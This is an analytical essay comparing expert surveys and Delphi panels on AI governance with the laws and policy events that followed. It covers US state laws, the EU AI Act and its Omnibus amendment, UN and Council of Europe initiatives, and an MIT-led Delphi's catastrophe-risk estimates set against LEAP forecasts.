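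California's AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Both laws focus on disclosure. New York will require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish reports on them and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Developers above that threshold with revenue of more than $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

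Neither state requires independent audits. Illinois will require them annually from 2028, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the most significant difference between the three laws. The Illinois audits will check whether a company complies with the law. This is closer to auditing a company's governance, which survey respondents scored at only 1.3, than to auditing each powerful model before release, which they scored at 1.8.

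**The US federal government.** An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments, and explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing before release (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed to regulation. Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, which may improve the prospects for a federal law, but federal policy remains unchanged at the end of 2026.

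The federal government did act on usage restrictions, but in a way the survey had not asked about. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain export licences for two models, Mythos and Fable, after researchers found that users could bypass their safety guardrails. Mills writes that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

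The position in late 2026 was therefore as follows.

| Practice (98% agreement in 2023) | Leading companies | European Union | California (in force) and New York (from January 2027) | US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | Common in 2023; signatories now promise it | Required | Indirect, through published safety frameworks | Not required |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Under way in 2023; signatories now promise them | Required | Indirect, through published safety frameworks | Not required |
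| Outside audits before release | Planned by OpenAI in 2023; signatories now promise outside evaluation, with exemptions | In the code, with two exemptions | Not required | Not required |
| Usage restrictions | Partly in use in 2023; signatories promise appropriate safety measures | Risk reduction required; restricting access is one option | Indirect, through published safety frameworks | Not required |
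| Outside red teaming | Red teaming common in 2023; signatories may use it | Adversarial testing required, but not by outsiders | Not required | Not required |

The number of the five practices that count as correctly forecast depends almost entirely on the criterion. If US federal law had to require them, the score is zero. If European rules had to include them in some form, it is five. If those rules had to match what respondents endorsed, with outsiders doing the work and no exemptions, it is two, or three if output filters count as a usage restriction. A 2023 forecast that gave outside audits a 98 per cent chance could therefore be counted as right in the EU but wrong in the United States.

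The percentages also do not distinguish the practices that spread from those that did not. All five had the same figure, yet outside audits have been much harder to get into law than risk assessments. Some measures lower on the list did better. Reporting safety incidents ranked tenth by average score, and it is the only practice that all three states have made a direct legal duty. Notifying a state body before release ranked 46th, but signatories of the European code must send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model before putting it on the market. These are selected examples, and a proper test would set a criterion for each of the fifty statements and check whether higher scores went with more adoption.

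Such a test would also need a baseline. Some of the statements described what labs were already doing, so someone who had never seen the survey could have predicted that labs would keep assessing risks and red teaming their models, and been largely right. Outside audits are a more informative case because only one company had announced plans for them. The result there is mixed. The European code includes a qualified promise of outside audits, Illinois will require yearly compliance audits from 2028, and Congress has passed no requirement.

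The experts may also have helped to bring about what happened in Europe. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the survey, was vice-chair of a working group that drafted the code. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who answered the survey, now chairs the scientific panel that advises on the AI Act. Their roles support the premise that experts influence policymakers, at least in Brussels. They also make the overlap between the survey and the code poor evidence that expert agreement predicts policy elsewhere, since no comparable group of respondents was drafting law for Congress.

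In 2023, the information that bore directly on adoption came from the workshop. Schuett and colleagues asked attendees what stood in the way of best practices. They answered that a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did too, that each lab feared a less responsible one would develop the technology first, that cooperation might break competition law, and that a record of known risks could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A forecaster would have found these answers more useful than the percentages, though nobody attached probabilities to them.

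### Statements about evidence and about research

Schuett and colleagues wrote that they wanted to find out what labs should do, and they meant the result to guide companies, regulators and standards bodies. Two other well-known documents have different purposes, stated about as plainly.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. According to the British chair's statement, the report would summarise existing research and not make policy or regulatory recommendations. Yoshua Bengio led the 96 experts who wrote the first full edition, published in 2025. A panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD advised them. The second edition, published in February 2026, also summarises evidence.

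The authors judge sources by their originality, impact and openness about methods, and do not require peer review. The report therefore depends on expert judgement about the state of the evidence. A reader can learn from it how reliable current tests of dangerous capabilities are. It does not show that experts want compulsory testing, still less that compulsory testing is coming.

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference of researchers in Singapore in April 2025. It builds on the International AI Safety Report, which covers what scientists know, by recommending what they should study next. It sorts research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The consensus is about where effort should go, and its recommendations are addressed mainly to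 researchers and funders. Listing a problem as a priority does not predict that anyone will fund or solve it, and if anything, problems are listed because they are still unsolved.

These documents serve very different purposes, as their treatment of outside testing shows. An evidence summary can report what such tests have detected and missed, a research agenda can call for better ones, and a survey can find that 98 per cent of respondents want labs to commission them, even if no legislature requires any.

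In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus, which he defines as general agreement among experts that rests on rigorous evidence built up over time. He regards the International AI Safety Report as the best available synthesis and argues that it should remain a synthesis. He found no established process for forming consensus, and he proposes that one be created by NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024.

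His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. Governments and organisations nominate its experts, and a bureau selects among them for expertise and for balance of region, gender and discipline. The authors reach agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they record dissenting views and use standard terms, such as "likely", that stand for stated ranges of probability. The 2023 AI survey used none of these methods, and its "98 per cent" is a share of respondents, not a probability.

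Bommasani anticipates the objection that AI researchers disagree too much, and answers that the aim is to find agreement where it exists, not to create it everywhere. He concedes that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money, but thinks the conference can manage this in much the same way as it handles conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. The United Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

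A process of this kind could improve the factual part of a recommendation. Researchers might agree on how often outside evaluators catch dangerous capabilities that a company's own staff miss, which would reduce disagreement about how much a rule requiring outside evaluation would lower risk. Bommasani wants the consensus to help policymakers prioritise measures that are technically feasible and supported by research, but it would not show what governments will adopt.

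## Panels that rate the same outcome for desirability and for probability

Schuett and colleagues asked what AI companies should do, but not what they would do. Other researchers asked the same experts to rate an outcome for both desirability and probability, so readers can compare what the experts want with what they expect, and later check the expectations against events. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Governing rapid technological change* to study the future of AI governance in Europe. They found a desirability-probability gap, a difference between how much experts want an outcome and how likely they think it is.

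### The European panel of 2024

The researchers, at the think tank Demos Helsinki, invited 203 experts in April 2024, and 29 (14 per cent) took part. Ten came from think tanks and nonprofit organisations, nine from universities, seven from the European Commission or the European Parliament, and only three from industry. Twenty-two people answered the first questionnaire, 19 answered the second, and 12 answered both.

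The exercise was a Policy Delphi, but participants had no chance to revise their answers in light of the group's results, the step that usually defines a Delphi. The second questionnaire gave only the general findings of the first. Ojanen and colleagues explained that the first round had produced a great deal of text, that they had let new people join, and that they wanted a wide range of options more than agreement. The ratings therefore come from at most 22 people, who each answered once without seeing one another's answers. A single respondent accounts for about 4.5 percentage points.

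The first questionnaire contained eight statements about the future. Respondents rated each for probability, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), and for desirability, from 1 (very undesirable) to 5 (very desirable), with 3 as neutral on both scales. The average ratings were as follows.

| Outcome | Desirability | Probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 | +1.47 |
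| New ways for citizens to take part in EU AI governance, such as citizen panels | 4.14 | 2.82 | +1.32 |
| Public digital infrastructure and open-source systems at the core of a successful EU approach | 3.95 | 3.09 | +0.86 |
| A powerful, well-resourced European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | +0.68 |
| The AI Act's risk-based approach proves future-proof | 3.70 | 3.10 | +0.60 |
| Severe safety restrictions on ever larger models in the next few years | 3.33 | 2.68 | +0.65 |
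| EU rules hinder innovation and drive companies and talent away | 1.86 | 2.64 | −0.78 |
| AI develops too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years | 1.67 | 4.18 | −2.51 |

Of the 21 people who rated the desirability of robust global governance, twelve chose 5, six chose 4, two chose 3 and one chose 2, for a mean of 4.38. Of the 22 who rated its probability, one chose 5, five chose 4, eight chose 3, seven chose 2 and one chose 1, for a mean of 2.91. So 86 per cent thought it desirable and 27 per cent thought it likely, counting ratings of 4 or 5.

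The statement about the pace of AI has the opposite pattern. Eighteen of 22 respondents thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation, and 18 of 21 thought this undesirable.

The panel's average ratings don't quite support Ojanen and colleagues' conclusion that experts saw the interventions they most wanted, citizen participation and international governance, as the most improbable. The panel gave lower probabilities to severe restrictions on large models, which it wanted less, and to EU rules driving companies away, which it did not want at all. It was also split on how likely global governance was, with eight people calling it unlikely or very unlikely, six calling it likely or very likely, and eight neutral.

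The panel rated six of the eight outcomes as desirable on average, and rated the probability of all six between 2.68 and 3.23, close to neutral. If panelists had no idea what would happen and had answered 3 to every probability question, the gap between desirability and probability for global governance would still have been 1.38 (4.38 − 3), almost as large as the actual 1.47. For citizen participation, it would have been 1.14, against an actual 1.32. Much of the gap on these outcomes could therefore come from strong wishes and uncertainty rather than great pessimism. The panel made only one firm prediction, that governments would fall behind.

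The differences in the table are also only a rough guide. The two scales use the same numbers, but a step from "desirable" to "very desirable" need not equal a step from "likely" to "very likely", and nobody told the respondents what probability "likely" stood for.

### Neutral answers and forced rankings

Ojanen and colleagues measured consensus by adding up the responses for two neighbouring answers on the five-point scale. They called consensus high if the largest such pair held more than 80 per cent of the responses, medium if more than 70 per cent, and low if more than 60 per cent. The rule allows one of the two answers to be "neutral".

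This matters most for the statement that governments would severely restrict large models. Of 22 respondents, one rated this very unlikely, nine unlikely, nine neutral, two likely and one very likely. The paper adds the neutral and unlikely answers, but not the very unlikely one, and reports the resulting 18 of 22 (82 per cent) as high consensus on "neutral to unlikely". Someone who remembers only "high consensus" and "unlikely" may think that four in five experts expected no severe restrictions, when only ten of 22 (45 per cent) did.

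The paper also groups neutral respondents with whichever neighbouring group was larger. They join the pessimists on global governance ("neutral to unlikely", 68 per cent) and the optimists on the AI Act's durability ("neutral to likely", 67 per cent). A neutral answer might mean that the chances are about even, that the respondent has no opinion, or that the question is too vague to answer. Turoff's scales have no neutral grade, so they would have avoided this ambiguity but forced some of these experts to guess.

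Citizen participation was the second most desirable of the eight outcomes, but it came last when the panel ranked five aspects of AI governance by importance. Ojanen and colleagues suggest that experts favour democratic input but put technical regulation first when they have to choose, perhaps because they doubt that participation is feasible. This is a reason for caution about surveys that rate items one at a time, like the 2023 survey, because such ratings ignore trade-offs.

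The ranking is weak evidence. Each of 21 respondents ranked the five aspects from 1 to 5, so aspects of equal importance would each have a total of 63. The actual totals ran from 59 for transparency, fairness and trustworthiness, which came first, to 66 for citizen participation. If one person who put transparency first and participation last had swapped them, transparency would have totalled 63 and participation 62, moving participation from last place to first. Respondents also said they found ranking difficult and saw many options as equally important. The researchers dropped ranking questions from the second round.

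In the same questionnaire, respondents chose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach from a list of ten. Ten of the 22 picked the lack of ways for citizens and civil society to take part. By weighted score, this gap came second, behind the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies, although the same people put citizen participation at the bottom on another question.

### What had happened by December 2026

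The deadline for global governance has not passed, but the UN has taken several steps since the survey. It created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025 (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026), and the panel first met in March 2026. The panel is meant to give governments a shared body of evidence for policymaking (Council on Foreign Relations, *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*). It published a preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society in Geneva (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026).

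The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024, a few months after the survey. It is legally binding on countries that ratify it. The EU ratified it in May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and by mid-June the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories. According to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, it takes effect only after five states ratify it, at least three of them members of the Council. Canada, Japan and Israel had signed but not ratified it in June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

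Whether this amounts to "robust instruments of global AI governance" depends on the word "robust". If the existence of a UN body or a signed treaty is enough, the outcome has already happened, four years early. If "robust" requires a body that can issue binding rules to the countries where the leading developers are based, neither the UN panel nor the Geneva meeting qualifies. Scoring the expert panel's 27 per cent estimate requires choosing between such readings. The respondents may not have had the UN in mind. In the second round, they rated five forums for potential importance to global cooperation, and the UN system scored lowest, at 2.79 out of 5, compared with 3.63 for bodies that write technical standards.

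In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN panel, said that AI was outpacing governments' ability to adapt (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). This is another expert making the same forecast, which doesn't confirm it. Events in Europe offer better evidence, though it is mixed.

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. Most of these duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028. The preamble gives late technical standards and the late appointment of national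 authorities as the reasons. These are delays in Europe's own preparations, which is not quite the same as failing to keep up with AI.

The same law also bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Its preamble cites the widespread use of such systems since the Act was adopted in 2024. Lawmakers closed this gap in two years, but the survey statement has no criterion for whether that counts as keeping up. If a single regulatory gap in one country is enough to show that governments have not kept up, the forecast could hardly fail, which makes the panel's confidence less impressive.

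The panel was close to neutral on whether the Act's risk-based approach would prove "future-proof and appropriate" as general-purpose AI became more capable. The statement has no deadline or test for "future-proof", so events can't settle whether it was right. The EU amended the Act through the Omnibus before the Act's main duties had applied. The National Law Review (2026) calls this the first substantive amendment and warns companies against treating it as a broad pause. Some readers might take the change as evidence that the approach was not future-proof, while others might answer that the risk categories survived and that a future-proof law is one that can change. The panel rated regular updating as the second most important means of future-proofing the rules, and it meant updates through implementing and delegated acts, which are quicker than passing a new law.

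The panel's top priority for keeping the rules up to date was money and staff for the AI Office and national authorities, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for importance. The European AI Office is the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. While the Omnibus package was still a proposal, Ojanen and colleagues warned that it might take enforcement tools away from authorities. The final law gave the office more power over AI systems at EU level by extending its exclusive supervision of systems built on general-purpose models and setting out its powers to inspect and fine companies. The preamble's wording on resources, that the Commission "should" provide adequate staff and money subject to the EU's budget procedure, is itself a recommendation. The panel's deadline for a powerful and well-resourced office is 2029, and that statement would have been easy to score if a budget figure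 had been set in advance.

**Restrictions on large models.** Ojanen and colleagues wrote in December 2025, when they published their results, that events had borne out the panel's doubts about severe restrictions. Six months later the US government demanded export licences for two Anthropic models, as the previous section described. Whether that counts as severe restriction depends on whether "severely restricted" refers to AI models in general or to any important model, and on which country's restrictions matter. If it refers to models in general, the panel was right to lean towards "unlikely", though it leaned only slightly, with nine neutral answers.

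The statement on citizen participation has no word as vague as "robust", but it has no deadline, and "new participatory mechanisms" is broad. The Omnibus, for example, envisages a forum, the Apply AI Alliance, where the wider community can discuss AI literacy. That could count as a participatory mechanism, though it is far from a citizen panel with a say over policy. The claim that EU rules will drive companies and skilled workers away is harder still to test. Investigators could count departures, but they would need to estimate how many would have left anyway.

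The second round consisted mostly of recommendations, and its results show how advice differs from forecasts. Eighty per cent of respondents disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation, such as codes of practice for general-purpose AI. The EU published such a code the following year, although it is backed by legal duties. Respondents also rated writing standards with industry the second least important of six factors in keeping the rules future-proof. Late standards then became one of the main official reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. Because the question was about importance, the low rating was not a failed forecast, but it was a poor guide to where the law would run into trouble.

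### The earlier Delphi on AI ethics

Stahl, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring ethics and human rights in artificial intelligence*, had already collected both kinds of rating, between October 2019 and October 2020. They approached 231 experts, most of them European, and received 41, 26 and 43 usable responses in three rounds. In the first round, they asked open questions about ethical problems and possible remedies. From the answers and their own research, they drew up 52 measures: 18 regulatory, eight technical and 26 others, such as education campaigns and codes of conduct.

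In the second round, respondents rated each measure from 1 to 5 in answer to three questions:

- **desirability**: would you like to have the measure?
- **feasibility**: is it possible in theory?
- **probability**: is it likely in reality that someone will put it in place?

The last question is close to asking for an adoption probability, though it has no date. Across all 52 measures, desirability averaged 3.99, feasibility 3.62 and probability 3.21.

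The order did not hold for every measure. Respondents thought high-level expert groups and ethical codes of conduct more probable than desirable. Both already existed and were highly visible, so these ratings partly described the present. Formal complaints procedures scored much higher for feasibility than for probability, which suggests respondents thought organisations could set them up but would not.

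In the third round, respondents chose three priorities from the 15 measures with the highest overall scores. Stahl and colleagues had hoped for a consensus but did not find one. The most popular choice, methods for testing AI systems thoroughly, received 16 votes from 43 respondents. Those who chose it disagreed about who should do the work, naming "global experts", "Europe", "industries" and an "AI coalition". Stahl and colleagues suspected that "AI" was too broad a subject because it covers many different technologies, and that the problems and remedies were too interconnected to rank separately.

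They were also surprised that no regulatory measure reached the top 15 and that 12 of the bottom 15 were regulatory. The scoring explains part of this. The overall score was the average of desirability, feasibility and probability, which favoured measures that were easy or already under way. For example, a new law that scored 4.6, 3.2 and 2.7 on the three scales would average 3.5 and rank below a campaign that scored 3.9 on all of them, even though the experts wanted the law more. The averaging does not explain all of it, because regulatory measures had the lowest average on each scale, including desirability. But the cut-off meant that nobody in the final round could choose a law from the list, so the absence of laws from the final priorities is a result of the second round's scoring and not a separate finding.

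Averaging also complicates comparisons between the two panels. Ojanen and colleagues note that citizens' juries were among the least supported measures in the earlier study, where they scored 2.82 overall. Their own panel rated citizen participation 4.14 for desirability alone. Averaging its desirability and probability ratings gives 3.48, which is closer to 2.82 but still higher.

Some of the regulatory measures on the 2020 list have since been adopted. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new AI under a regulator's supervision, and the EU ratified the binding Council of Europe convention in 2026. Respondents had rated about 95 per cent of the regulatory measures below 3.5 for probability. A score around 3 is close to neutral, so they did not rule these measures out, but their ratings gave little indication that Europe would soon pass a comprehensive AI law.

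### Explanations for the gap

Ojanen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to AI developing faster than law and partly to politics. They argue that regulation can impose short-term costs on voters while its benefits arrive later, that large technology companies have great influence over what seems possible, and that talk of a race towards superintelligence makes governments fear that the most desirable policies would mean losing. Some respondents' comments fit this account. One pointed out that even the EU, among the regions most open to regulation, had settled for basic safeguards on the largest open-source models.

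But the ratings do not test these causes, and the 2020 results fit poorly with the argument about a race. Over the six outcomes that the 2024 panel wanted, desirability averaged 3.90 and probability 2.97, a gap of 0.93. In 2020, before ChatGPT and much of the recent talk of a race, the gap was already 0.78, though on a different list of measures. Experts on policy panels may normally want more than they expect, and Ojanen and colleagues accept that the tension is not unique to AI.

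In 2020, respondents also rated feasibility separately, which splits the gap between desirability and probability into two steps. Ratings fell by 0.37 from desirability to feasibility and by a further 0.41 from feasibility to probability. About half of the gap therefore came from doubt that anyone would act even where action was possible. If slow institutions were the main obstacle, most of the gap should have appeared in the first step, when respondents judged what was possible. The 2024 panel had no feasibility question for its eight statements, so its ratings alone cannot separate the two obstacles.

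Panel composition could also widen the gap by raising the desirability ratings. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that having few industry respondents might have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation. Suppose ten more people from industry had joined the first round, rated the desirability of global governance at 2, and matched the panel's average probability rating. Average desirability would fall from 4.38 to (92 + 20) ÷ 31 = 3.61, and the gap would fall from 1.47 to 0.70, with no change in the forecast. The actual effect might be smaller, because people in industry do not always resist regulation. In the 2023 survey, lab employees supported the list of safety practices more strongly than academics did.

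Who sits on a panel can also affect its probability ratings. Five of the 22 first-round respondents worked for the Commission or the Parliament and were judging whether their own institutions would succeed. They may have had better information than outsiders, or more reason to be hopeful. Desirability bias, the tendency to think a wanted outcome more likely, would have made the gap between the panel's two ratings look smaller than it was.

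## Risk ratings, responsibility scores and percentages of experts who agree

Ojanen and colleagues' panel expressed probability in grades such as "likely", which few readers would take for an exact forecast. Other exercises publish percentages, which are easier to misread. A figure of 21 per cent may be the average chance a panel gives to an event, the share of the panel that picked an answer from a list, or a guess about how other experts will vote.

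### A Delphi on 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is a Delphi study led by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three.

For each of 24 risks, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to MIT FutureTech, the question was "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from that risk over the next five years. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or damage on a similar scale in other areas, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy or a total surveillance state.

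Panellists answered for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce those risks. In the first scenario, the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. In the second, it stayed above 10 per cent for five.

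| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive races that lead developers to release unsafe systems | 16.6% | 7% |

These conditional forecasts will be hard to score. Since the survey closed, Illinois has passed its audit law and the US government has demanded export licences for two Anthropic models, so the business-as-usual condition has probably failed already. If no catastrophe happens by September 2030, defenders of the 21.5 per cent estimate can say that governments did not carry on as usual. The other scenario names no measures. Saeri and colleagues kept it brief because a specific figure, such as a share of national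 income, might have anchored people's answers, but they acknowledge that panellists may have imagined different policies. The fall from 21.5 to 12 per cent therefore shows how much panellists thought an unspecified package would help, and nobody asked them how likely governments were to adopt one.

For a reader interested in AI governance, the easiest figure to misread is the one for "governance failure", one of the 24 risks. The panellists put its probability under business as usual at about 14 per cent. This is the chance that inadequate regulation will lead to a catastrophe, not the chance that governance will fail. The same panellists might have thought it almost certain that regulation would be inadequate, much as most of Ojanen and colleagues' respondents rated it likely that AI would outpace governments.

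The averages also depend on who answered. Panellists rated only risks on which they claimed expertise, so the number of possible raters ranged from 163 for lack of transparency to 34 for environmental harm. Environmental harm is one of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations. Its average was 12 per cent, but it would have been about 9 per cent if two of the 34 had each rated the probability of catastrophe 45 percentage points lower. Saeri and colleagues note that people who rate their own specialism may be especially worried about it.

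They also report means, which a few high answers can raise. Suppose eight of ten panellists put the chance of a catastrophe at 2 per cent and the other two put it at 45 per cent. The mean is 10.6 per cent, high enough for the risk to join the list of 18, but the median is 2 per cent. Members of the real panel also differed sharply over how many points to put on catastrophe.

The percentages also depend on the scale. The team first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion because people testing the survey pointed out that some existing harms already exceeded the lower figure. The change left a loss of $50 billion without a level, because "severe" ends at $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues call the percentages summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies, and say that small changes to the scale could move individual risks across the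 10 per cent line.

### What the risks add up to

If 18 separate risks each have at least a 10 per cent chance of leading to a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does depends on how the risks are related. Suppose each probability is exactly 10 per cent. If all 18 describe the same disaster, the chance is 10 per cent. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9 to the power of 18, or about 0.15, so the chance of at least one is about 85 per cent. If the catastrophes tend to exclude one another, the chance can be higher, up to 100 per cent.

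The published averages narrow this range a little. The chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of the most likely one, so the minimum is 21.5 per cent. If the risks were independent, the chance would be over 90 per cent, because several of them have chances well above 10 per cent. With pragmatic mitigations, the minimum is 12 per cent, and the chance would be about 80 per cent if the risks were independent.

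The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of the range than it would be if the categories were independent, because they overlap heavily. If an AI system helped a terrorist group make a biological weapon, the deaths would count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". They might also count under "competitive dynamics" if the developer had rushed the system's release, and under "governance failure" if regulators had missed it.

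These totals may not reflect what any panellist believes, because panellists rated different sets of risks and nobody asked them about all 24 together. Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess the joint probability. MIT Sloan's press release, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), includes a similar warning against combining the figures.

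Publicity for the study did not always mention that the risk estimates assumed nothing would change. Michael Noetel, who worked on the study, said in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) that the experts saw "at least a 10 per cent" chance of catastrophe, unless something changed. That is correct, though the figures would have supported "at least 21 per cent". IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) opened with a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years and left out the condition.

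Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) offer a rough check. LEAP regularly collects forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and in May and June 2026 it asked about a major AI harm event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave such an event a 62 per cent chance by 2050. If one did occur, the experts gave a one-in-four chance that it would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 16 per cent by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155). The superforecasters' answers, 70 per cent and one in four, give about 18 per cent.

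LEAP's figure is lower than the Delphi's minimum of 21.5 per cent, but the panels answered different questions, so this doesn't show that they disagree.

| | 272-expert Delphi | LEAP |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | More than 1 million deaths, losses of $100 billion or more, or comparable damage to democracy, privacy and other areas | An AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage |
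| Deadline | September 2030 | 2031 |
| Condition | No additional measures against AI risks | None |
| Average | Mean | Median |
| Scope | Each of 24 risks separately | Any AI-driven event |

LEAP's much lower threshold for deaths should make its probability higher, because any event that killed a million people would also have killed 50. The other differences probably have the opposite effect. LEAP's forecasters could allow for governments taking action, while the Delphi panel had to assume they would not. The Delphi also counted damage to democracy and privacy, and some of its panellists added up losses over time instead of imagining a single event. One wrote about the cost of biased AI decisions in billions of dollars a year. Multiplying two medians also gives only an approximation, since the product may not match any one expert's forecast.

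Estimates can vary greatly with the definition of harm. When LEAP asked about a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population, the median expert put the probability by 2030 at 1 per cent if AI progressed rapidly and 0.08 per cent if it progressed slowly. Saeri and colleagues describe their ratings as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That is a loose test for figures of this size, because a factor of ten either way from 15 per cent covers everything from 1.5 per cent to 100 per cent.

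### Who is responsible

The Delphi panel also rated seven kinds of actor on their responsibility for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI and "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, received median ratings of 4 or 5 for most risks. People indirectly affected by AI received 2 or 3, although the panel thought them among the most vulnerable.

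Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of three things:

- **obligation**: how far the actor "should proactively lead or initiate efforts" against the risk;
- **capability**: how far the actor has the skills and resources to address it;
- **causal influence**: how far the actor causes or contributes to the harm.

Saying who is obliged to act is a recommendation, whereas capability and causal influence are matters of fact, even if they are hard to measure. Panellists gave a single number for all three, and each had to decide how to combine them, so nobody can now separate the recommendation from the rest of the score.

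A panellist might think that governments have a strong obligation to prevent AI-enabled fraud (5), a moderate ability to do so (3) and almost no part in causing it (1). Weighted equally, these scores average 3. But governance actors scored 4 or 5 for most risks, and few people would say that regulators cause most of the harm from AI, so panellists probably gave more weight to obligation. One of them wrote that it "ultimately falls on" governance actors to protect the public, which is a view about obligation.

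Written comments show that panellists used the scale in different ways. On discrimination by AI systems, one argued that users should carry more responsibility than developers, because holding a knife maker liable for stabbings would lead only to blunt knives. This argument concerns where blame ought to fall and what would happen if it fell elsewhere. Another gave a high rating to the companies that supply computing infrastructure, because they control which tools for detecting bias are available and at what price. This argument is mainly about capability and causal influence. Better data could help settle the second argument but only part of the first. Saeri and colleagues similarly consider disagreement over vulnerability largely empirical and disagreement over responsibility "largely normative".

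The study's publicity has the same ambiguity. On its website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Delphi findings* introduces the scores with the question of who experts think "should bear responsibility", which presents a mixed rating as a recommendation. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a panellist and one of the paper's many co-authors, told TechTarget that the groups most vulnerable to AI risks were also "the ones least responsible for them". This could mean that the public did not cause the risks, or that it has no duty to deal with them. The scores cannot show which of these the panel believed more strongly.

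They cannot forecast who will act, either. A panellist can give governments a 5 for responsibility and still expect them to do nothing.

### From ratings to enforceable rules

Saeri and colleagues conclude that reducing these risks requires governance measures such as regulation, liability, compulsory insurance and transparency requirements. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says more bluntly that "AI needs rules and systems to enforce them". The argument combines the panel's answers with claims that did not come from the panel.

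| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Five risks keep a catastrophe probability above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. | The panel's ratings |
| A 10% chance of catastrophe over five years is intolerable. | Risk rules from other fields |
| Developers and governance actors have the main responsibility for reducing the risks. | The panel's responsibility scores |
| Developers will not do enough voluntarily, because a company that slows down for safety loses ground to its rivals. | Economic theory, and comments from some panellists |
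| So AI needs enforceable rules. | The study's conclusion |

The second step is the premise about tolerable risk. Without it, a probability of 12 per cent does not lead to any advice. Saeri and colleagues support the premise by citing US government guidelines on dam safety and tolerable risk. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, compared AI with nuclear power and aviation and called the findings "a call to arms".

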